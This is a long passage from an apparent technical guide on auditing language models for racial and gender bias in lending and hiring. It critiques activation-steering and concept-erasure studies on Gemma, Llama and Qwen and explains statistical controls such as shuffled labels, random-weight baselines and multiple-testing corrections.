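Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio, and differed only in the applicant's name, which came from either a list of 15 names typical of Black Americans or a list of 15 typical of white Americans. The prompt told Gemma to act as an expert underwriter and answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny. The researchers blocked all tokens except "A" and "B" and recorded the decision margin.

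Gemma approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. The verdicts differed in 22 pairs. In 12 of these it approved only the white applicant, and in 10 only the Black applicant. The cautious version of McNemar's test gives

(12 − 10 − 1)² / 22 = 0.045

and p = 0.83, so a split this even is what chance would produce. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The decision margins were also about the same for both groups at every level of credit score.

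Gemma's approval rate rose with the credit score, so it wasn't ignoring the applications. But the prompt was very short, with no lender, lending policy or limit on the number of loans. Karvonen and Marks also found only small gaps in hiring until they added details about the employer. A language model is also unlikely to be given this task, because ordinary credit models usually predict better from tables of figures. The result is good evidence of equal treatment under this prompt, but weak evidence about how the model would treat a full loan file.

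### A difference of about one per cent

For each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the white applicants' average activation at the last token from the Black applicants' average. The length of this difference vector grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as the model amplifying information about race and then suppressing it at the final step.

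The difference vector has to start at zero, because the last token is the same in both applications and attention hasn't yet brought in anything from the name. Its later growth is harder to interpret, because activations get longer with depth. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that their average length in a different Gemma model, with 46 layers, was about 940 at the first layer, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last. In the mortgage study, the difference vector was about 1 per cent of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where its growth begins, and at layer 46, where it peaks, so it grew roughly in proportion to them.

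The share matters more than the length because each layer rescales its input before using it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that a layer's computation therefore depends far more on the activation's direction than on its length. The measurements show that Gemma keeps information that distinguishes the two groups of names through nearly all its layers, but they don't show that the signal gets stronger between layers 24 and 46.

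The drop to 8 may also result from rescaling. The software library that the researchers used normally returns the last activation after a final rescaling, which would shrink the difference vector along with everything else. Their measurements of the cosine similarity between the activations in each pair also suggest this. Cosine similarity is 1 when two activations point in exactly the same direction, whatever their lengths. It was close to 1 at every layer and dipped slightly at the last one. If the last layer had removed the racial difference, the similarity should have risen.

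### Pushing applications towards the other group

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it to the activations of individual applications:

h′ = h + d × α × μ

Here h is the activation at one layer and μ is that layer's difference vector. The sign d is +1 for a push towards the Black average and −1 for one towards the white average. The strength α ranged from 0 to 40, and at strength 1 the push equals the average natural gap between the groups. The steering test used 100 pairs of applications. Before steering, Gemma had approved 32 white applicants and 31 Black applicants.

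| Verdict before steering | Push | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| White applicant, approved | towards the Black average | nearly all, at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black applicant, approved | towards the white average | few |
| White applicant, denied | towards the Black average | few |
| Black applicant, denied | towards the white average | few |

The researchers describe this as a bias that works in one direction, which no test of the decisions could have revealed. But two of the rows add little evidence for this. If a push towards the Black average lowers the margin, a denied application will stay denied when pushed that way, and an approved one will stay approved when pushed the other way. The evidence of asymmetry is the contrast between the first and last rows.

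That contrast could come from where the applications started. Suppose the typical approved application has a margin of 1, the typical denied one has a margin of −3, and steering moves margins by 2 in either direction. Steering would then reverse the typical approval but not the typical denial, even though it moved both margins equally. Tripathy and Buckmann report how many verdicts changed under steering, but not how far the margins moved, which would show whether steering has a larger effect in one direction.

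The strength is a bigger problem. If the difference vector is 1 per cent as long as the activation, strength 40 adds a vector 40 per cent as long. This moves a white applicant's activation past the average for Black applicants by about 39 times the gap between the two averages. Individual applications vary around the averages, so some may naturally lie several gaps away. The study doesn't report this spread, but a name would need an extraordinary effect to move an application by 40 gaps.

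The outcome test already covers a shift in activation of about natural strength. Replacing a white name with a Black one moves the activation by one gap on average, and Gemma's approval rates and margins stayed the same when the names were swapped.

Steering often has an effect only at great strength. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Llama to translate English into Spanish and Qwen to put verbs into the past tense. They compared prompts whose worked examples showed the task correctly with prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. The vectors that worked were 26 times as long in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen, as the typical difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt. These vectors produced 82 per cent of the effect of copying in the activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer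 in Llama, and 54 per cent in Qwen. At natural length, they produced less than 2 per cent.

### Controls of unequal size

Steering in the late layers had little effect, although the difference vectors are longest there. To test whether these vectors still carry information relevant to the decision, Tripathy and Buckmann added the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at strength 10, while layer 24's own vector needed a strength of about 40 to reverse nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that the late layers carry a strong signal about race that the model has learned not to use.

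But they added the vectors at their original lengths, so layer 46's vector might work at a lower strength simply because it is longer. The difference vector is about 1 per cent of the activation at both layers, so if Gemma's activations are five times as long at layer 46 as at layer 24, the vector is too. Adding it at strength 10 would then change the activation by as much as adding layer 24's vector at strength 50. Shortening it to the length of layer 24's vector would distinguish between the two explanations.

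The weak effect of steering in late layers can also be explained without a learned safeguard. After steering at layer 22, 26 more layers can turn the change into a different verdict. After layer 46, almost no computation remains, so steering there changes the verdict only if it happens to point directly towards "A" or "B".

The placebo test has a similar weakness. The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter, even as a share of the activations, and reversed far fewer approvals. This is useful evidence that the original vector isn't just the effect of changing the name. But two names of the same race also differ in many ways, and those differences largely cancel when averaged, so the average can be short even when the individual differences are large. For example, (4, 1) and (−4, 1) each have a length of about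 4.1, but their average, (0, 1), has a length of 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found this cancellation in other steering data, where the individual differences were of similar length but their averages varied widely.

For the same reason, the placebo test doesn't show that the race vector's effect comes from its direction. If the race vector has a length of 100 and the placebo vector a length of 20, then at strength 40 the race vector's push is 4,000 and the placebo's is 800. The study reports no placebo test in which the two pushes were the same size.

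Other studies show that such a test could go either way. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and vectors chosen to disrupt the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while all three controls had effects near zero. Shih and colleagues found that only the vector for the right task worked in Llama, but in Qwen, three other vectors made from prompts, including one for a different task, worked at least as well at the same length. A random vector was much weaker in Qwen.

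The best control for the mortgage study would keep the names and applications and remove only the consistent racial label. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. For each pair of applications, the auditor tosses a coin to decide which one to subtract from the other, then averages the differences across pairs and scales the average to the length of the race vector. The auditor repeats this many times and checks whether the real race vector reverses more approvals than the shuffled vectors do. Some shuffled vectors will overlap with the real one by chance, so the auditor should also measure the overlap.

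The answer letters are another possible source of error. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from questions in which "A" meant taboo, "B" normal and "C" expected, then reassigned the letters. In all five new arrangements, the vector followed the letters more than the meanings, though on another data set it followed the meanings. The race vector was built by comparing names, not answers, so it is less likely to favour a letter. But every mortgage prompt used "A" for approval, and the version of Gemma without instruction training approved everyone, perhaps because "A" is the more common letter. Repeating the experiment with the letters swapped would show whether steering produces denials or just the letter "B".

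### Other models and the search for a race feature

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the study on two other open models of similar size, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both also treated the two groups equally, and their difference vectors grew across the layers. In Qwen, however, the asymmetry was reversed. Steering changed the most decisions when it pushed Black applicants towards the white average, and it worked best in later layers instead of the middle ones.

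The models may have learned different associations between race and credit, or a very large push may disrupt each model in its own way, regardless of what the vector represents. If both models had absorbed the same stereotype from similar text, we would expect the asymmetry to run the same way in both.

Steering did not reliably reverse Llama's decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of less than one half, although the prompt asked for only those answers. Steering had damaged the model's ability to follow the instruction, so a reversed decision would have meant little. The researchers suggest that Llama's smaller size may explain this, and they don't count it as evidence that Llama is more robust.

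They also used sparse autoencoders at four of Gemma's layers to look for individual features that represent race. They ranked about 16,000 features by how strongly each varied with the race of the name, after accounting for credit score, income and the other details. None of the top features was related to race. They suggest that Gemma spreads the information over many features, or that a dictionary of 16,000 is too small to include it. A difference of 1 per cent may also be small enough for the autoencoder to lose in its reconstruction error. Nobody has shown that the difference vector represents race rather than social class.

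### Does Gemma have a hidden bias?

The study gives good evidence for association, the first of Che and Li's four claims, because Gemma's activations differ consistently between the two groups of names. It gives partial evidence of control. Adding the vector changes decisions, but only at strengths far above natural, and the study had no controls of the same size. It gives no evidence of sufficiency or use, because Che and Li measure both as shares of a natural gap, and the study found no gap. As far as the decisions show, Gemma doesn't use race under this prompt.

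Gemma could still have a hidden bias like that of toy screener C, which adds a term for the group at one step and subtracts it at a later one. In that case, equal treatment depends on the subtraction. Gemma could also work like screener A, whose score contains no term for the group. The decisions would look the same either way, and a push at strength 40 doesn't tell the two apart, because a push that large might also change the verdict of a model that ignores race.

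An edit at natural strength could tell them apart. For example, the auditor could patch the race value from each Black application into the matching white one at layer 20 and record the change in the margin, then repeat this in the other direction and at several layers. Suppose the margin fell by 0.3 on average, while shuffled vectors of the same size changed it by 0.02. Since changing the whole name does not change the margin, something else in the model would have to be adding back about 0.3. The auditor could then look for that component, switch it off, and see whether a racial gap appears in ordinary applications.

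If no natural-strength edit at any layer changed the margin, the case for a hidden bias would be much weaker, though the model might still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changing the instructions or lightly retraining the model could produce a racial gap. Firms do make such changes, so these results are better evidence that Gemma's equal treatment is fragile than the steering results are. But they don't show that the gap comes from the difference vector, and retraining can teach a model a bias it didn't have before.

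A study of gender makes a stronger link between what a model encodes and what it later does. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) had three open models continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted how often the continuation made the friend a woman or a man. On a scale from −1 (always a man) to 1 (always a woman), Llama scored −0.90 for electricians before the researchers retrained it to be less biased and −0.17 afterward. But its activations for different professions still varied more along the gender direction than along random directions, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the activations.

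They then removed the gender direction at every layer. In the original model, this cut their measure of how sharply the professions divided by gender from 0.44 to 0.08. In the retrained model, an altered instruction had brought the division back to 0.39, and removing the direction cut it to 0.11. So the association that survived retraining seems to have contributed to the bias that returned. But part of the drop may have occurred because a model that can't represent gender has trouble writing "he" or "she" at all.

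Given ordinary instructions, the retrained model was less biased in the short continuations and in reading exercises for people learning English, but not in bedtime stories. A firm that tested only the first two would have wrongly concluded that the bias was gone.

A latent association can also matter when a firm uses a model's activations directly, such as by training its own credit classifier on them. Training that removes the association only from the model's answers gives no protection in this case. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that vision-language models represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female, yet some or most of the models answered "male" when they had to choose a gender for someone whose gender was unclear in the image. Any system that used these activations would still receive the female association.

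### Models that overlook race

In the mortgage study, models trained to be safe kept information about race and made fair decisions. Sun and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in Llama 3, where safety training made the model less likely to represent race in its early layers and more likely to pair "black" with negative words.

Differences between the cues explain most of the conflict. Sun and colleagues' main result concerns the words "black" and "white", which can also mean colours, but they also tested names such as DeShawn and Jake. To measure how the 8-billion-parameter model represented each cue, they copied its activations into a prompt containing a question about whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour, and recorded which answer became more likely. Positive scores mean colour and negative scores mean race.

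| Cue | After safety training | Before safety training |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Names | −0.35 | −0.04 |

Safety training made the model treat the ambiguous words as colours, but represent race much more strongly when the cue was a name. The behaviour of the larger, 70-billion-parameter model fit this pattern. It gave the negative word to the Black name in only 38.5 per cent of the tests with names, but to "black" in 91 per cent of the tests with the ambiguous words. Tripathy and Buckmann also used names, so the results of the two studies are consistent. Both show that a model can represent race without acting on it against Black people.

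The same pattern may hold in newer models. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that safety training suppresses bias in tasks that resemble a bias test but leaves stereotyped associations in place in other tasks. A short mortgage form with a name on its first line may look like a bias test.

Tripathy and Buckmann regard the model's internal representation of race as a hazard that the model keeps under control, whereas Sun and colleagues argue that representing race triggers the model's caution. Sun and colleagues retrained the small Llama on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly referred to race, and the biased pairings fell from 97 to 42 per cent. Retraining only the first 20 layers worked as well, and retraining only the last 12 worked less well. Retraining the early layers also reduced agreement with openly racist statements from 61 to 12 per cent. But the examples also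 discussed unequal treatment, so they may have taught the model to be careful about race as well as to recognize it.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) also concludes that models often need some demographic information to be accurate and fair, though less than they usually encode. An auditor could test this in Gemma by erasing the race direction and running the 1,500 pairs again. If approvals stayed equal, the information wasn't needed to keep them equal under that prompt. If Black applicants began to lose approvals, the information would have been helping to keep the decisions fair, even though it looked like a hidden bias.

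## Removing an inference from the decision

Suppose an auditor concludes that the bookkeeping firm's screener infers that Julia Moreno is a woman and marks her down for it. The firm could try to remove the penalty by erasing the inferred sex from the model's activations whenever it reads a résumé. This also tests the auditor's explanation. If the gap between women's and men's interview rates closes once later layers can't distinguish women from men, the inference probably caused the gap. If the gap remains, the model may also encode the inference elsewhere, or the gap may have another cause.

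If removing an inference closes the gap between groups, that doesn't prove the inference caused the gap, because the removal may have damaged the model. For example, a screener so damaged that it rejects every applicant has no gap.

### Moving everyone to the midpoint

The simplest kind of erasure, which *MidSteer* (2026) describes, measures how far an activation lies along the direction and subtracts all of it:

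v′ = v − (v·u)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and v·u is the activation's value along it. In the earlier example with two numbers, the women's average was (4, 5), the men's was (1, 1), and u was (0.6, 0.8). J. Moreno's activation, (4, 3), has a value of 4.8, so simple projection gives

(4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84)

Every applicant now has a value of 0. The women's average was 6.4 and the men's was 1.4, so 0 is further in the male direction than the average man's value. Suppose later layers take 0.1 off the decision margin for each unit of value. The edit then raises the average woman's margin by 0.64 and the average man's by 0.14. This closes the gap, but it also makes the screener more lenient towards both groups.

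The problem can be much worse in a real model, whose activations may lie far from zero. If the two averages were 1,005 and 1,000, simple projection would move every activation by about 1,000 to remove a difference of 5.

Affine concept editing, the method introduced in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), moves every activation to a chosen value b instead of 0:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

To neutralize an attribute, researchers set b to the midpoint between the two groups, here 3.9. J. Moreno's value is 0.9 above that, so her activation becomes

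(4, 3) − 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.46, 2.28)

The edit moves her activation by 0.9 instead of 4.8. With the same penalty of 0.1 per unit, the average woman's margin rises by 0.25, the average man's falls by 0.25, and the overall average does not change.

Both edits make the two groups' average activations identical. With affine editing, both averages become (2.5, 3). *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the averages are equal, and gives a formula for the smallest change that makes them equal. A nonlinear classifier may still tell the groups apart.

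### An edit that closed the hiring gaps

Karvonen and Marks used affine editing on the four open models that developed racial gaps of up to 11 points once the prompt described a real employer. They calculated one direction for race and one for gender at each layer, using short decision scenarios written by a language model. They divided each number in the difference vector by its normal variation so that a few very large numbers would not dominate the direction. They then moved the activations to the midpoints at every token and layer while the models screened real résumés.

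The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most conditions and less than 2.5 points in all of them, which the warnings in the prompts had failed to do. The conditions included a prompt with a strict limit on hiring and the test in which a college was the only cue to race.

Simple projection worked in early trials on Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect the cause is that Gemma 3's activation vectors are exceptionally long, which would fit the example with averages of 1,005 and 1,000.

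The table shows the side effects of affine editing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the prompts with employer details.

| Model | Change in general-knowledge score | Accepted before the edit | Accepted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 points | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.5 points | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.1 points | 83.1% | 86.7% |
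| Gemma 3 12B | −3.7 points | 53.5% | 67.0% |

With the simple prompts, where there was hardly any gap to close, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the table mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Raising one racial group's acceptance rate to the other's raises the average by half the gap. Averaged over the four warnings against discrimination, the largest racial gap in these models was 11 points, so closing it would add at most 5.5 points, and closing an equally large gender gap would add another 5.5. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general, possibly because the midpoints came from short invented scenarios, and activations for long résumés may lie elsewhere along the same directions. A firm that used this edit would have to reset its threshold.

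The result is fairly strong evidence that the removed inferences helped cause the gaps. After the edit, the models still accepted between 33 and 87 per cent of applicants in these prompts, so giving everyone the same verdict can't be what closed the gaps. Karvonen and Marks also derived the directions from different text rather than fitting them to the résumés.

### Searching for the part of an activation that carries race

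Nguyen and Tan had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of an activation that carries the name's effect on the decision:

1. The researchers take two applicants, such as Scott, who has good grades, and Deandre, who has poor ones.
2. They run the model on Scott's qualifications under Deandre's name and record the decision. A correct edit should produce this decision.
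3. They choose a subspace, which is a set of directions, and copy Deandre's values along those directions into Scott's run. The rest of Scott's activation stays as it was.
4. Over thousands of pairs, training adjusts the subspace until the edited decisions match the recorded ones as often as possible.

At the best layers, the decisions matched in 84 to 85 per cent of Gemma's test pairs and up to about 72 per cent of Llama's. The subspace that worked best for Gemma had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the activation's dimensions.

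Unlike a difference vector, this search picks out only what affects the decision. But because the researchers swapped whole names, the subspace may also encode sex or social class.

To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over applicants of all races. They measured bias by giving each profile four names, one for each racial group, and calculating how much the verdicts varied. A score of 0 means the name never affected the verdict, and the maximum is 50. The table also shows the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates.

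| Model and task | Bias score before | Bias score after | Highest and lowest before | Highest and lowest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | white 62%, Black 50% | Black 63%, white 58% |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | white 70%, Black 62% | Black 68%, white and Asian 66% |
| Llama, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | Asian 56%, white 51% | white 56%, Asian 50% |
| Llama, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | Asian 83%, white 50% | white 85%, Asian 20% |

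The score fell by 57 and 38 per cent in Gemma and by 32 per cent in Llama's admissions decisions, but it rose by 41 per cent in Llama's hiring decisions. In all four cases, the most and least favoured groups swapped places, though in Gemma's hiring decisions the formerly most favoured group tied with Asian applicants for least favoured. Something outside the subspace may push the other way, as the second step of toy screener C does, and removing the subspace would then leave that influence unopposed.

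Setting the subspace to zero instead of the average cut Gemma's admissions score further, to 2.6. But in hiring, it made Gemma reject every applicant, and so did zeroing a random subspace of the same size. Simple projection has the same weakness.

The edit's effect also depended on the layout of the prompt. When Nguyen and Tan presented the applicant's profile as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, an edit using the subspace learned from sentences reduced Gemma's acceptance rate from 41 per cent to 4 per cent. The bias score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, so anyone who saw only that score would think the edit had worked.

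Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer. Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer, so later layers could still bring in information from the name through attention. This may explain much of why Karvonen and Marks had more success, but their models were also at least four times as large. Running both methods on the same model would help separate the two explanations.

Nguyen and Tan's models also responded badly to instructions. Telling Gemma not to discriminate more than doubled its bias score in hiring, and stronger wording made it reject everyone. Nguyen and Tan note, however, that prompting worked better than editing activations on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering models in general.

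### Removing the stereotype but keeping the recognition

Erasing a gender direction weakens everything the model does with gender, including choosing "her" in a letter about J. Moreno. Shan and Mueller, who made Gemma-2-9B stereotype less while it still recognized names, compared four ways of choosing which sparse autoencoder features to switch off at each layer:

- Attribution selects the 100 features that contribute most to the answer the model gives.
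- Correlation selects the 100 features whose activity most closely tracks the group.
- The overlap method selects features that appear on both lists.
- Attribution without overlap selects features that appear only on the attribution list.

They measured how far the model's assignment of groups to professions departed from an even split for race and gender, and from American labour statistics for education. The table shows how this skew changed. They chose the race and gender features using the task of labelling names, and the education features using the task of assigning degrees to professions. Before any edit, the model labelled the race of 94.9 per cent of names correctly.

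| Features switched off | Skew by race | Race of names labelled correctly | Skew by gender | Skew by education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | −34% | 92.9% | −6% | +75% |
| Correlation | +24% | 95.2% | −4% | −31% |
| Overlap | +96% | 95.1% | about 0 | −5% |
| Attribution without overlap | −32% | 93.1% | −7% | +70% |

Removing the attribution features cut the racial skew by a third, and the model still recognized race in nearly as many names. But the same method made the education skew much worse, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost every profession. Before the change, it chose a bachelor's degree for teachers in 75 per cent of cases and a master's in the rest. Afterward, it always chose a bachelor's.

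The effect also varied by job, which the average doesn't show. Removing the attribution features for race reduced the skew for engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters. When the prompt asked for the label before the word instead of after it, all four methods made the racial skew worse and name recognition less accurate.

The strongest attribution features respond to things like dates, computer code and technical prose, not to demographic groups. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to certain groups. The features might instead help the model produce its list of labels, in which case removing them could change the answers for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Removing attribution features made the output about 30 per cent less fluent on average, by a standard measure, but the loss was only about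 3 per cent for the race features in the table, which counts against this second explanation.

Results were better on a more natural test, in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of the test's sentences, the correct answer goes against a gender stereotype. Removing the attribution features for gender raised accuracy on these sentences from 70 to 80 per cent. The other three methods did almost as well, so the choice of features hardly mattered on this test.

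Researchers have tried to reduce social bias with features since at least 2024, when Anthropic tested turning individual features up or down in a Claude model. Difference vectors have largely replaced features for removing a concept that someone can already name, and Karvonen and Marks describe them as the standard method. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examined a method in which a person identifies the irrelevant features in a classifier and switches them off. It found that autoencoders weren't needed to remove gender bias from a classifier of short biographies, and that such a simple data set is a poor test of these methods.

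### How a closed gap can mislead

Erasing a model's representation of group membership does not stop the model from using a proxy directly. Toy screener D never computes the group, so erasing a group direction learned from names would not change its preference for club members or its unequal interview rates.

Removing names from the résumés instead still lets the model infer the applicant's group from what remains. Across 18 models, Tan and colleagues found that languages on a résumé helped models infer ethnicity, and that hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. An internal edit can remove such inferences whatever cue they come from, as it did in the college test, but it can't remove a penalty the model applies to the hobby itself.

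An edit can also harm a group that nobody measured. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind of bias can affect others for better or worse. In one run, the model's score for preferring sensible text fell by more than 20 per cent on a dimension that the edit hadn't targeted. Karvonen and Marks compared Black applicants with white applicants, and men with women. Their edit also moves the model's activations for Asian and Latino applicants along the Black–white direction, which could change those applicants' interview rates.

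Combinations of groups need separate checks too. Suppose a screener interviews 60 per cent of Black women and white men, and 40 per cent of Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the interview rate is 50 per cent for each race and each sex, so an audit that checks race and sex separately would find no disparity.

The behaviour may also return by a different route. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, showed that behaviour suppressed by switching off features could return while those features stayed off. Later parts of the model can also compensate for an edit, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of these parts already oppose earlier ones in the unedited model. Suppose one step lowers women's margins by 0.5 and a later step responds by adding back 0.3, for a net penalty of 0.2. Deleting the earlier step removes both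 effects, so the margin rises by only 0.2, and the auditor underestimates how much that step lowered women's margins.

Finally, an edit can remove a distinction that the decision needs. Suppose that 80 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men in an auditor's sample are qualified. Each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one, and the second is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The women's average is (0.8, 1), the men's is (0.2, 0), and the difference vector is (0.6, 1), which points partly towards qualification. After the auditor erases it, applicants differ only in the first number minus 0.6 times the second:

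| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 0.4 | 1 |
| Unqualified | −0.6 | 0 |

Women and men now both average 0.2, so a linear probe can predict gender no better than chance. But the edit, which was meant to remove bias, has made qualified women score 0.6 lower than qualified men, and a firm that interviewed everyone above 0.5 would reject every qualified woman.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is general for yes-or-no attributes and tasks. If the two are associated, erasing the attribute across the whole population either destroys the linear signal for the task or leaves the attribute readable among people with the same task label. They demonstrated this with chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After they erased the tube attribute, a tube classifier did worse than guessing from the diagnosis,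 so the erasure seemed to have worked, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

Their remedy is to erase the difference between groups separately within each task label, which recovered most of the lost accuracy in diagnosis. In hiring, matched pairs are a simpler solution because they give both groups the same qualifications. In the example, the difference vector becomes (0, 1), and erasing it leaves qualification intact.

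### Checks after an edit

An auditor who has edited the bookkeeping firm's screener should run these checks before the firm relies on it:

1. Rerun the outcome audit with the firm's own prompt, then with the same information in a different layout. Report each group's interview rate alongside the gap.
2. Repeat the edit with random directions, or a random subspace of the same size. When Nguyen and Tan applied a subspace learned from admissions to hiring, Gemma's bias score fell from 7.3 to 2.7, but removing a random subspace also cut it to 4.0.
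3. Check that qualifications still count. For example, reduce J. Moreno's six years of ledger work to one and see whether her margin falls by as much as it did before the edit.
4. Measure interview rates for groups that the edit didn't target and for combinations of groups.
5. Change one possible proxy at a time, such as a college or a club, and see whether the verdict still moves.
6. Train new probes on the edited activations, including a nonlinear one, and test them on new résumés. Test strong and weak applicants separately. As He and colleagues point out, LEACE guarantees that a linear probe will fail on the data used to build the edit, so failure there is no evidence that the edit works on new applicants.
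7. Repeat the checks whenever the firm retrains the model. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined steering edits built permanently into a model's weights, and found that the original behaviour could return after routine further training even though the edits were still in place.

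## Checking that the method finds bias only where there is bias

Suppose an auditing company examines 100 hiring models, 10 of which infer an applicant's sex and mark women down for it. The company flags 8 of these 10 as biased, along with 9 of the 90 that treat women fairly. More than half of the 17 flagged models are then unbiased.

An auditor can estimate both kinds of error, false alarms and missed biases, before reporting on a real system. In a blank control, the auditor applies the method to material that contains no bias and counts the false alarms. In a planted control, the auditor applies it to a model deliberately trained to be biased and measures how often it misses the bias.

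### Searching 16,000 features

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. Activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict which situations were emotional. The analysis tested each point in the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests.

If an auditor tests 16,000 autoencoder features for a response to women's names at a significance threshold of 0.05, about 800 will pass by chance even if none really respond. If 200 features do respond and all of them pass, about 790 others will still pass by chance, so about four in five features on the auditor's list will be false hits.

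The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 16,000, or about 3 in a million. A feature's average difference between the two names must then be about 4.7 standard errors from zero instead of 2, so the auditor needs nearly four times as many pairs of résumés to have the same chance of detecting it.

For a list of leads, a gentler rule is often enough. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the features from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares the one at rank k with

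0.05 × k / 16,000

The auditor finds the last feature in the ranking whose p-value is below the limit for its rank, and keeps that feature and all those ranked before it. At rank 200, for example, the limit is about 0.0006. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the features kept this way are false hits.

Shuffling the labels within each pair, the same control that would suit the mortgage study, also corrects for testing many features. After each shuffle, the auditor reruns the whole search and records the largest difference that any feature shows. After 100 rounds, a real finding should exceed nearly all of the recorded values. If the auditor also tried several layers and token positions, each round should search them too.

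### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

These corrections guard only against chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pattern can be too strong to be luck and still show nothing about what the model has learned. It collects cases like that of the untrained X-ray network, in which researchers applied interpretability methods to random weights. Probes recovered information from these networks with high accuracy, sparse autoencoders found features that seemed meaningful, and researchers found circuits, small sets of components that supposedly carry out a task. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that methods for matching a network's internals to a proposed algorithm can also succeed on random networks. The subspace search that Nguyen and Tan used to locate race is one of these methods, although it has less freedom to fit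 than the most flexible versions.

Méloux and colleagues propose a simple test. The researcher makes B copies of the network with fresh random weights, runs the same analysis on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

They tried this on BERT, an older language model from Google, with 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better than probes on the random copies only in the middle layers.

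As in Garg's comparisons, much of the information is already in the words. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and random layers scramble that clue without destroying it. In another experiment, the researchers probed a small open model for the latitude and longitude of named places. They kept the model's learned list of numbers for each word and randomized only the layers above. These lists alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the lists, and the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

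A gender probe on a hiring model has the same weakness, because the model's numbers for "Julia" probably already resemble those for other women's names. Suppose the probe is 96 per cent accurate on the bookkeeping firm's screener. On 20 copies that keep the original numbers for each word but have random layers, it averages 91 per cent and never exceeds 93. The p-value is 0.048, and the trained layers add about 5 points to the copies' average. The auditor should report those 5 points alongside the 96 per cent.

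Each blank control rules out a different mistake.

| Blank control | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The probe learned the task from the text |
| Learned word lists, random layers | The information came with the words, and the later layers added nothing |
| Shuffled group labels | The pattern is a product of chance and a large search |
| Two names from the same group | The effect comes from changing any name |

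Randomizing the model's weights is a better control for probes than for tests of decisions, because a random network's "yes" and "no" are meaningless. For patching and steering, the auditor should instead use shuffled labels or names from the same group.

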